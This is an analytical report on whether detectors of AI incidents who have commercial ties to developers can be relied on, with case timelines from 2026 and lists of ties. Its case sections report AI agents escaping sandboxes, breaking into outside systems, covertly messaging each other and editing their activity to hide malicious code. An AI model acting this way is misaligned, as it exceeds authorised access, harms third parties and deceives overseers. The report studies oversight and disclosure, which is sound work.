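# Independence of AI incident detection when the detector has commercial ties to the developer

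## What an AI incident is, who detects it and what independence means

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or goes beyond what its operators authorised in a way that could cause harm. The company that built the system sometimes notices after someone else does, or not at all. A firm that the company pays for testing, a customer, the business that rents out the servers or the victim may notice instead. Many of these parties also do business with the company, and may lose money, work or access if they speak up. Accountants have argued for decades about how far to rely on someone with such ties, while the argument in AI is only a few years old.

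In a case from July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment for tests), reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were looking for the answers to the test they were taking (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026, *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*). This was an incident because the models accessed systems without permission, and it would have been one even if they had taken nothing. A model's ability to break into computers is not in itself an incident, however worrying.

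OpenAI was the developer, meaning the company that built the AI system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "developer" only for companies that train models from scratch or significantly extend what a model can do. By that definition, a bank that puts another company's chatbot on its website is a customer.

A detector is any person or organisation in a position to notice an incident, whether or not detection is its job. Hugging Face was a detector because its security team noticed suspicious activity. It was also the affected party, meaning the person or organisation outside the developer that the incident harmed or put at risk.

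A commercial tie is anything of value that the detector gets, or hopes to get, from doing business with the developer. The most obvious kind is a fee. According to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, the Israeli firm Irregular tests advanced models before launch and works with developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. Free computing power and access to models also count. Developers offer credits for safety research, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, and a university group that runs its experiments on such credits has a tie even though no money changes hands. A tied detector is one that has a commercial tie to the developer whose system it observes, and the term does not imply wrongdoing.

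### Evaluating a model and detecting an incident

Most writing on outside scrutiny of AI concerns evaluation, which differs from detection. An evaluator sets a system tasks, often before release, and measures what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's testing body, UK AISI, described three tiers of evaluation, from automated tests that take a few days to expert probing that can take several weeks. It called the result a snapshot and thought the science too young to certify any system as safe. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says outside assessors can complement developers' own assessments of capabilities and mitigations by confirming claims, adding independence of method and supplementing expertise.

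Detection means noticing an incident that has happened or is happening, whether in public use, inside the developer's offices or during an evaluation. It requires activity logs, network records and complaints, and someone with time to read them. A test can accurately measure a model's hacking skill while nobody notices that the model is hacking a real company. Something close to this happened to Anthropic. Its models broke into three outside companies through a testing environment that a contractor had accidentally connected to the internet, and nobody detected the break-ins at the time.

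Silence is also harder to notice in incident detection than in evaluation. A developer that orders an evaluation expects a report by a certain date, and everyone involved can see when it is missing. But nobody expects a report about an incident they have never heard of, so a detector can keep quiet without anyone noticing. Safeguards that work for evaluators may therefore fall short for detectors.

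### Five steps from event to public knowledge

Before the public can learn of an incident, someone has to look for it, notice it, record it, tell the developer and tell outsiders. These steps happen in sequence, so a failure at any step can keep the public from finding out, and a commercial tie can affect all five.

Detecting an incident starts with looking for it, a step that is easy to skip. Anthropic found its break-ins months later, when it went back through its records after OpenAI's announcement, though the traces had been there all along. A commercial tie can narrow the search before it begins. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that involve non-public information. A firm hired only to score a model's hacking skill has little reason to spend unbilled hours on network logs.

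To notice an incident, an observer must understand what they see. Globes reported that experts interviewed by CNBC thought monitoring could have caught the models' internet connection in time to stop the tests. A commercial tie can weaken detection even without fear or greed, because an analyst who has heard from the client that an environment is sealed will tend to interpret an odd connection as part of the exercise.

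The detector then has to record and classify the event. Irregular's spokesperson described the breaches involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and added that there were "no current open issues". Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the spokesperson would not clarify whether "issues" meant misconfigurations or incidents still unknown to the public. "Misconfiguration" may be accurate, but a detector that wants to please a client would also prefer that word, and an event recorded as a configuration fault may never reach the people who handle incidents.

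Telling the developer is usually the easiest step for a detector with commercial ties to it, because the developer is the detector's customer and has reason to want to know. Sometimes the developer notices the problem first and tells the detector. Anthropic suspected from its own data that its model had reached the internet and notified Irregular, whereas Meta learned of its case from Irregular. Telling the developer is harder when the detector's own mistake helped cause the event.

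Outsiders, including the affected party, the authorities and the public, are the last to learn of an incident. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular told four developers in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests, but the public learned of the cases in stages, Google's last. In August, Irregular declined to go into details when asked whether other clients had had the same problem.

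A testing firm can reasonably argue that it should keep its findings confidential because a developer that feared publicity would show it less. The ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) applies similar reasoning. It forbids accountants to disclose what they learn from a client unless the client agrees or a legal or professional duty or right applies, because clients share information more freely with people who will not pass it on. The argument's weakness is that the affected party suffers the consequences of the silence but had no say in the contract.

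Freedman and Hadfield, who support a bill in the US Congress to license independent verifiers, conclude that the public knows of the 2026 breaches only because the companies chose to disclose them. That seems right for Anthropic's break-ins, but it is too strong for the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had noticed the attack and could have disclosed it itself.

### Who can notice, and what each can see

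| Detector | What it can usually see | What that view depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Training, internal use, activity logs, incident files | Their jobs |
| Paid testing firms | The model under test, the test environment and its logs | A contract with the developer |
| Embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's) | Much of what staff see | The developer's permission |
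| Non-profit evaluators | Often only the public product; a few get early or deeper access | The developer's goodwill, sometimes its funding |
| Customers | What the system does in their own business | A licence from the developer |
| Cloud hosts | Load and network traffic on the machines they rent out | The developer's custom |
| Victims | Intrusions and losses on their own side | Nothing from the developer |
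| Government institutes | Unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off | Agreements with developers, or legal powers |
| Journalists and unpaid researchers | Public products, leaks, victims' accounts | Public access and willing sources |

The right-hand column shows the central difficulty. The detectors with the most access usually got it from the developer, who can often revoke it. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, while a select few had early or privileged access. They describe a dilemma in which a company has inside knowledge but also a stake in the answer, while an outsider without a stake often lacks the access needed to judge the risk.

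Victims are the main exception. Hugging Face needed nobody's permission to monitor its own servers. But a victim sees only what happens on its own systems, so it may find an intruder without being able to tell that the intruder was an AI system, or whose system it was.

Government institutes also depend on developers for access. To test models well, UK AISI wanted a version of the model without its trained-in refusals, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, a way to train the model further, and regular talks with the developer's specialists, all of which only the developer can supply. Some institutes are also better placed than others. Ten governments and blocs, from Kenya to the European Union, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026). Adan and colleagues reviewed the network's three published joint tests and found that the institutes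 leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks and annotated data, but they found no record of it running a model.

The same paper covers twelve African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access behind them never reached more than partial independence. This result comes partly from the scoring, because the paper counts the ability to continue without a provider's approval as a component of independence. Its explanation of the mechanism is still useful. Drawing on earlier work by Whittaker, the paper describes researchers who avoid findings that might endanger their future access, without anyone having to censor them.

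Deeper access also has limits. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits and consider the top two not yet feasible. At the lowest level, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value and cannot detect undisclosed systems or deliberate concealment. Auditors could catch most concealment only at the top two levels.

Detectors with commercial ties to the developer can still be useful. Developers may use some dangerous systems only internally, where no journalist, customer or unpaid researcher will come across them. Excluding every outside detector with ties would leave only the developer's own staff to monitor these systems.

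### Independence in fact and in appearance

IESBA distinguishes independence in fact, which it calls independence of mind, from independence in appearance. A person has independence of mind when they reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the person's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

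That third party is imaginary and need not be an accountant, but understands the work and weighs every relevant fact that the accountant knew or could reasonably have known at the time. The test is therefore stricter than public opinion in one respect, since a tie counts even when the public has never heard of it. This matters in AI because evaluators usually work under confidential contracts and developers sometimes do not name them.

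A detector can be independent in fact without appearing so, or the reverse. A paid testing firm may promptly report every incident, yet an outsider who knows about the fees has reason to doubt its independence. An academic with no contract or funding from the developer may appear independent and still drop a finding because she fears losing access to the model. Since nobody can inspect a state of mind, rules on independence mostly address circumstances that outsiders can check.

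IESBA sorts the dangers to independence into five threats. The definitions below follow the code; the examples apply them to AI.

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest sways the person's judgement. A testing firm with high fee dependence (the share of its income, in money or in kind, that comes from one developer) puts off reporting a break-in until it has signed next year's contract.
- Self-review: the person fails to judge earlier work properly because it is their own or a colleague's. Irregular faces this threat when it investigates a fault in its own test environment.
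- Advocacy: the person promotes a client's position so far that objectivity suffers. A consultancy that has recommended a developer's system to hospitals insists, after the system gives a wrong dose, that a nurse misused it.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the person too sympathetic or too accepting. An embedded evaluator who has eaten lunch with the same engineers for a year takes their word for a strange entry in the logs.
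- Intimidation: real or perceived pressure deters the person from acting objectively. A researcher leaves a finding out of a paper because the developer could close her account or threaten to sue, risks that Adan and colleagues note for people who probe models.

The code permits a threat that the accountant judges to be at an acceptable level, meaning one at which the informed third party would probably still find that the accountant complies with the code's principles. When one situation creates several threats, the accountant considers their combined effect. If the level is too high, the accountant must remove the interest or relationship that creates the threat, apply safeguards that reduce it to an acceptable level, or decline or end the work.

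The scheme fits some detectors of AI incidents better than others. It assumes a profession with training requirements, monitoring and disciplinary procedures, and AI evaluators have little of that so far. Customers, cloud hosts and victims do not belong to such a profession at all. They also cannot refuse the role, as an accountant can as a last resort. A testing firm can turn down a contract, but a company whose servers are under attack witnesses the incident whether it wants to or not.

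## Reconstructing who noticed an incident and who was told

Outsiders can often find out when a detector learned of an incident and whom it informed. Comparing those dates with what other parties knew at the time is the first task in judging whether the detector can be relied on. Six dates cover most cases:

- Event: the day on which the incident happened, or the first and last days if it went on for longer.
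- First notice: the day on which someone first saw a trace of the event, and who that was.
- Developer told: the day on which the developer heard about it. If the developer noticed first, this is the same day as first notice.
- Affected party told: the day on which the affected party heard about it. One incident can have several affected parties, each with its own date.
- Authority told: the day on which the police, a regulator or another public body heard about it.
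- Public told: the day of the first public statement, and of any later statement that names the developer.

The differences between these dates are the delays. The time from the event to first notice depends mostly on who was looking and with what tools. The later delays depend on what people did once they knew, so a wish to protect a client is more likely to affect those delays.

Each party is a good source for what it knew and a weaker one for what others knew. If a company gives only the month, the delay can only be stated as a range from the shortest possible to the longest. Saving a copy of every statement also helps, because companies revise them. OpenAI (2026) kept adding updates to *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, its first post on the July attack. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI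 gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face amended its account to make clear that the agents had not compromised Modal Labs, a cloud company whose customer's software they had used.

### Irregular and its four clients

Irregular ran hacking exercises for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google in a test environment that should have had no internet connection. Published accounts disagree about when the models broke into real systems. Constantin puts the incidents in May, but Anthropic dates the earliest of its cases to April in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic has the records of its own tests, so April is the better date for its models. May probably fits Google, whose confirmation prompted Constantin's article. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) gives no date for its incident.

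Anthropic, a paying customer of Irregular, noticed the incidents before Irregular did. It began reviewing old test records on Thursday 23 July, found suspicious ones the same day and halted its hacking evaluations. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, which came from six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. Anthropic writes that neither company had known about the open connection until then. Its account of what Irregular knew is second-hand, but it is consistent with Irregular's later statement that it told the relevant developers in late July.

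The search took about a day, although the earliest evidence was about three months old. Anthropic concedes that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that live monitoring would have helped expose the problem sooner. PyPI, the public registry of Python software, automatically removed a malicious package about an hour after one of Anthropic's models published it, but the removal did not alert Anthropic or Irregular.

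On Monday 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations whose systems its models had entered. The two it reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to reach the third on 30 July. The malicious package had also run on 15 machines. One belonged to a security company that was one of the three organisations, but Anthropic does not mention contacting the owners of the other 14.

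Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. It can have been the first to tell at most three developers, not four as Constantin says, because Anthropic already knew. If Irregular first learned of the problem on 27 July, the "late July" date for Meta and Google falls between 27 and 31 July.

Anthropic went public on 30 July, OpenAI on 4 August and Meta on 5 August. Google confirmed its case around 18 September, after press inquiries. Outsiders had reason to ask about Google in August, when Irregular's website listed it as a customer, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. Martin reported on 7 August that Irregular refused to discuss its other clients. By its own later account, Irregular had already told the developers concerned by then, so it must have known about Google's case.

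For another six weeks, the public knew of only three of the four affected developers that Irregular knew about. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, and its investigation was still under way. None of the companies answered Martin's question about whether the police had contacted them, and Google's case was not yet public.

Irregular's failure to notice the break-ins is weak evidence about the effect of its fees, because Anthropic had access to the transcripts and missed them too. Irregular's behaviour afterwards is more informative. It informed OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic, but left the public announcements to its clients. A contractor bound by confidentiality would do the same whether or not it feared losing income, so the dates are not enough to tell which motive it had. Neither developer is likely to argue publicly about who should have noticed, since both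 thank Irregular for its cooperation and plan to keep working with it.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. The company did not know which model powered the agents or who was running them. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

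Hugging Face most likely noticed the intrusion on Monday 13 July, though it did not name the day. It wrote on a Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which points to that Monday or later. The agents' last action came on the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). An automatic warning may have come sooner. The intruder had spread through Hugging Face's systems over the weekend, and the improvements the company announced included an alert that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

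The sources also give different dates for the start of the attack. Forlini's timeline begins on 9 July, while OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Both can be right if the attacker spent two days preparing elsewhere before breaking in on 11 July. That fits Hugging Face's account, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* (2026), which traces the attacker's actions back to the early hours of 9 July but counts only about two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure.

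OpenAI had seen warning signs well before then. Its technical report lists three:

- Around 26 May, 46 days before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared software service. The team also saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, 14 days before, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
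- On 5 July, six days before, responders investigated an outage and found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the software service. OpenAI took the service offline and introduced new restrictions, and its hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or grasp its significance, although an internal team had seen such messages in May. Those dates are weeks apart, so a timeline should record who inside a company noticed something, when they noticed it, and when the news reached people with the power to act.

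Agents had also used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack. The May use was still unauthorised and could have caused harm, so a complete record would treat it as a separate incident with its own six dates.

OpenAI learned of the July attack from Hugging Face's post. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under 16 July, but the technical report is the more direct source. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI's own research systems. The next day OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced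 two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

Each company held part of the evidence, and comparing the parts took a few hours. The victim's decision to publish helped. OpenAI might have made the connection without it, since its own tools raised the alert of 19 July and the stolen credentials pointed to Hugging Face.

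The published dates for when OpenAI first noticed signs of a problem got earlier as the investigation went on. In late July, Forlini cited a Reuters report that OpenAI employees had begun to see signs of an escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. A week later, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reported, based on accounts of a conference talk by OpenAI staff, that the company had discovered the agents' messages in early July. The technical report put the first sighting at around 26 May. This lengthened the delay before OpenAI made the connection on 20 July from one or two days to 55. The signs in May concerned earlier behaviour, not the attack itself, but anyone who relied on the first statements would not have known about them.

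These internal dates are based largely on OpenAI's own records. Forlini reported that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release redacted logs of what the agents did. OpenAI arranged for the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, but Hugging Face did not know whose agents were involved when it published, within about three days of noticing the incident. It therefore had no reason to protect a client, which makes the prompt publication weaker evidence of independence. Its conduct after 20 July is a better test. On 27 July, by then knowing that the agents were OpenAI's, it published a detailed technical timeline with contributions from OpenAI. Forlini's printout of the timeline ran to 23 pages, while OpenAI's own update the next day had seven bullet points.

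That update also disclosed that the models had broken into four accounts on four publicly available services. Forlini quotes OpenAI's promise to "notify service owners directly", so some affected parties may have learned of the break-ins a week or more after OpenAI disclosed its own role.

### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI does not depend on developers' fees. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

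On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. People outside the institute had probably noticed a problem first. One agent had proposed malicious code to a public software project and, when someone challenged it publicly, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The agent must still have been running to make those edits, so the challenge came before the alert or less than an hour after it. Whoever objected to the code had no way of knowing that it came from a government test.

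OpenAI heard on 3 August, six days after the alert, and published its own account the next day. UK AISI went public the same day as OpenAI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). UK AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, before publishing, and worked with GitHub to notify the users the model had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties, but does not give dates for any of these steps or for when it told Anthropic.

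The record is more reliable here than in Irregular's case because the tester and a developer each published an account, and the two agree. In both accounts, the activity began on 25 July, the alert came on 28 July, and there were 19 actions, two of them by OpenAI's model.

UK AISI took longer to tell OpenAI than Irregular did, though only Irregular had fees at stake. But Irregular already had Anthropic's findings, while UK AISI first had to work through 122 runs. OpenAI said on 4 August that it would establish clearer notification processes for outside tests, which suggests that the existing arrangements had left room for delay.

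UK AISI received no fees, but it was not disinterested either, because it had designed the test and so faced what accountants call a self-review threat. It still published several facts that reflected badly on it. Nothing was in place to monitor the evaluation as it ran, so general security monitoring detected the activity after the fact. AISI also admits that it was too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved. It is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

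### The Australian Medicare portal

The fourth case concerns OpenAI's systems and the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The event took place in June, OpenAI found it in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September. The government was both the affected party and the authority, so 10 September is the date for both.

Only the months of the first two dates are known, so the delays can only be given as ranges. Detection took between 32 and 91 days, and OpenAI knew for between 10 and 40 days before the government did. Checking logs and confirming whose systems were involved could easily take ten days, but a delay of forty would need an explanation, so the exact day of discovery in August matters.

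OpenAI found this event itself, so a contractor's wish to please its client cannot explain the time between the discovery and when the government heard of it. Developers have their own reasons to delay, and a comparison that looked only at outside detectors would overstate those detectors' share of the blame.

### Comparing the delays

The first table lists the dates. Irregular's environment has four rows, one for each developer, and a dash marks a missing date.

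| Case | Event | First notice | Developer told | Affected party told | Authority told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, Anthropic's models | From April | 23 July, Anthropic | Noticed first; told Irregular on 27 July | From 27 July; one of three not yet reached on 30 July | – | 30 July |
| Irregular, OpenAI's models | – | By 29 July, Irregular | 29 July | By 4 August | – | 4 August |
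| Irregular, Meta's model | – | Late July, Irregular | Late July | – | – | 5 August |
| Irregular, Google's model | May | Late July, Irregular | Late July | – | – | About 18 September |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Probably 13 July, Hugging Face; earlier warning signs at OpenAI | 16 July, by public post; made the connection on 20 July | Noticed first | By 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
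| UK AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July, UK AISI | OpenAI on 3 August; Anthropic – | By 4 August | Detector is a public body | 4 August |
| Medicare portal | June | August, OpenAI | Noticed first | 10 September | 10 September | – |

The second table gives the delays in days, counted from the first day of each event. The delays for Meta and Google rest on the assumption that Irregular noticed the events and told both companies between 27 and 31 July.

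| Case | Event to first notice | First notice to affected party | Developer's knowledge to public statement | Event to public statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, Anthropic's models | 84–113 | 4 or more | 7 | 91–120 |
| Irregular, OpenAI's models | – | – | 6 | – |
| Irregular, Meta's model | – | – | 5–9 | – |
| Irregular, Google's model | 57–91 | – | 49–53 | 110–140 |
| Hugging Face | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
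| UK AISI | 3 | 7 at most | 1 (OpenAI) | 10 |
| Medicare portal | 32–91 | 10–40 | – | – |

Hugging Face and UK AISI noticed incidents within about three days because they were monitoring their systems live. Detection took weeks or months when the evidence was in old records. This suggests that live monitoring matters more for detection than whether the observer has commercial ties to the developer. But live monitoring does not guarantee a response, as OpenAI's handling of its alerts in June and early July showed.

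Developers usually disclosed an incident within about a week of learning of it. Google took seven weeks and made its statement after press inquiries, so it might otherwise have stayed silent, but a long delay can also have innocent explanations. Investigations take time, and publishing early can expose a weakness before it is fixed. OpenAI, for instance, did not name the product in which its agents had found a flaw until 28 July, and Forlini reported the next day that the manufacturer had confirmed a fix. Affected organisations may also want privacy, and Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect these organisations.

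These reasons justify delay in telling the public far better than they justify delay in telling the people whose systems an agent has entered, who may need to change passwords or check for damage. Google may have told the three affected companies in July. If so, its seven weeks of public silence look much less serious, whatever the law required.

The comparison cannot show that commercial ties slow disclosure. It covers only four cases, and the harm differed greatly between them. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, while UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. An attack in progress also needs a faster response than an entry in a three-month-old log. The paid contractor, the victim, the public institute and the developer also differed in many ways besides their sources of income.

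The cases are also not independent of one another. Hugging Face's post helped OpenAI identify its own agents, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic's findings reached Irregular, which told the other developers. Five of the seven rows therefore depend at least partly on one victim's decision to publish. If Hugging Face had not published, the cases in Irregular's environment might have come to light much later or not at all.

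Both tables also leave out every incident that is still secret. If a detector noticed something in the spring of 2026 and told nobody, its delay is longer than any in the tables, and outsiders can't measure it. The typical delay across all incidents may therefore be longer than the typical delay in the tables.

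## Listing a detector's ties and what each can do

Dates can show that a detector was slow to speak, but they seldom show why. Irregular's silence about Google, for example, fits both a duty of confidentiality and a fear of losing a client. A list of the detector's commercial ties helps narrow down the reasons, because each tie suggests which of the five steps (looking, noticing, recording, telling the developer and telling outsiders) is likely to fail. The dates can then support or contradict that prediction. It is best to draw up the list before studying how the detector behaved, because people can find a motive for almost any outcome once they know it.

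Each entry should record what the detector gets, roughly what it is worth, when it began, who at the developer can take it away, and who at the detector benefits. A contract may earn a sales director a bonus but bring nothing to the analyst who reads the logs, so the two may feel differently about an awkward finding.

### Eight kinds of tie

| Tie | How it can influence the detector | Steps most at risk |
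|---|---|---|
| Fees for current work | The developer sets the scope and can decline to renew | Looking, telling outsiders |
| Contracts the detector hopes to win | The detector wants to seem easy to work with | Recording, telling outsiders |
| Ownership | An incident lowers the value of shares, or hurts the owner's other business | Looking, telling outsiders |
| Resale or partnership business | An incident makes a product that the detector sells or recommends less attractive | Recording, telling outsiders |
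| Free computing power and model access | The developer can withdraw what the detector needs for its work | Looking, telling outsiders |
| Help offered after an incident | An affected party may soften its account to get the help | Telling outsiders |
| Staff who came from the developer or hope to join it | Friendship, shared assumptions and career plans | Noticing, recording |
| Funders who hold stakes in the developer | A damaging finding costs the funder money | Looking, telling outsiders |

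Telling the developer is missing from the right-hand column because most of these ties make that step easier.

Some fees leave more room for pressure than others. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the evaluator generally asks for a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome of its work, as well as grants and investments from organisations it evaluates. A good argument for this combination is that a fixed price for a defined job depends less on the developer's goodwill than a gift does. But even with a ban on outcome-based pay, a developer can still reward a convenient result by hiring the same evaluator again.

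Contracts that a detector hopes to win are harder to document because there may be nothing in writing. A firm that does a first evaluation for free may hope to be paid for a second. It is worth asking a detector about bids, negotiations and informal promises as well as signed agreements.

Free access can matter as much as money. Barnes, the founder of the non-profit evaluator METR, listed it among her organisation's conflicting incentives. Developers gave METR free access to models for its evaluations, and several also did so for unrelated research. A developer displeased by an evaluation could therefore cut off the access METR used for other research. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over outside evaluators.

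Staff links can bias a detector for or against the developer. A former employee may trust old colleagues too readily or, after leaving in anger, be too quick to blame them. Someone who hopes to be hired by the developer has a more straightforward reason to please it. Former employees may still own shares, which should be listed as a separate financial tie. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, bars people from evaluating a developer's systems if they, their spouse or their dependants have a significant financial interest in that developer.

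### Accenture

Accenture, a consultancy, inspects Anthropic's models, uses them and helps to sell them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) announced that Accenture would supply Anthropic with embedded evaluators. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the project. Its staff will try to make the models misbehave, assess whether the models follow human intentions and test the safeguards. Anthropic writes that embedded evaluators can also report incidents, which makes Accenture a detector.

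The first tie is the fee, which Anthropic pays Accenture directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

The second, older tie is with Accenture. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with the company, and the two planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They also launched a joint product for corporate technology chiefs and agreed to invest together in a centre inside Accenture to design new services. Tens of thousands of Accenture's programmers were to use Claude Code, the programming version of Claude, and Anthropic called this its largest deployment. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc,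 2026) notes that it was still the largest in September 2026.

The second tie could matter more than the first. If an embedded evaluator learned that Claude had deleted a customer's records without authorisation, Accenture's consultants would have to explain the incident to every client they had advised to use Claude. An Accenture partner with sales targets for Claude could put pressure on the evaluator even if Anthropic did not. Recording the incident and telling outsiders about it are the steps most at risk, and the record might blame the customer's settings.

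Anyone assessing Accenture should therefore ask whether Faculty's evaluators report to a manager who also profits from selling Claude. When NPR asked about the potential conflict of interest, Anthropic did not respond and Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which NPR found did not acknowledge or address it.

The best argument for Accenture as a detector is that it has its own reasons to find faults. Its programmers rely on Claude Code, so both Accenture and the clients it advises will suffer if Claude Code misbehaves. Anthropic also argues that Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice. These points make it plausible that Accenture will look hard for faults and report them to Anthropic, but they do less to explain why it would tell anyone else.

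Accenture can also work with other developers. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the evaluation deal is not exclusive, so Accenture will evaluate other developers and Anthropic will use other evaluators. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture announced a similar sales partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. A consultancy that can sell a competitor's model has less to fear from losing Anthropic. But it still needs companies to keep buying AI, and a serious incident at any developer could discourage them.

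On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter with minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. According to The Straits Times, the conditions were that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, that its rewards should not depend on its findings, and that it should have no other significant commercial business with the companies. Accenture appears to meet the ownership condition, and neither company has described any payment that depends on findings. Accenture seems unlikely to meet the condition on other business, given the 30,000 trained staff and the joint business group.

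### METR

METR is a California non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Its ties to developers are almost the opposite of Accenture's. It takes no fees from them, but it has many personal links to them and depends heavily on them for access.

METR is funded by donations and writes that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It now also refuses donations from employees of leading AI developers, though Barnes once wrote that METR was open to them if they made up less than half of its funding and none came from senior decision-makers. METR can now afford to refuse this money. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026).

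METR still receives "significant free tokens", its term for free use of the developers' models. According to NPR, METR disclosed in one report that this and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to keep relations with AI companies cordial. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also admitted that the need for good working relationships had influenced the project's design, including a "silent exit option" for participating companies. The name suggests that a company could withdraw without METR telling the public. Evaluators rarely document how a tie changed their work, and here it affected the last step, telling outsiders. The admission is not evidence that METR concealed an incident.

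METR became more dependent on Anthropic for access in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR employees hardware, office space and access to internal systems. The arrangement, described in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lets them see much more than before, but it also means METR would lose more if its relationship with Anthropic worsened.

METR disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and that people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Christiano used to work at OpenAI and ran the research centre that METR grew out of.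 METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. A complete list of ties would also give the date he and OpenAI first discussed the post.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That reply addresses direct payment, but it does not cover ties to Anthropic investors who are neither AI companies nor their executives.

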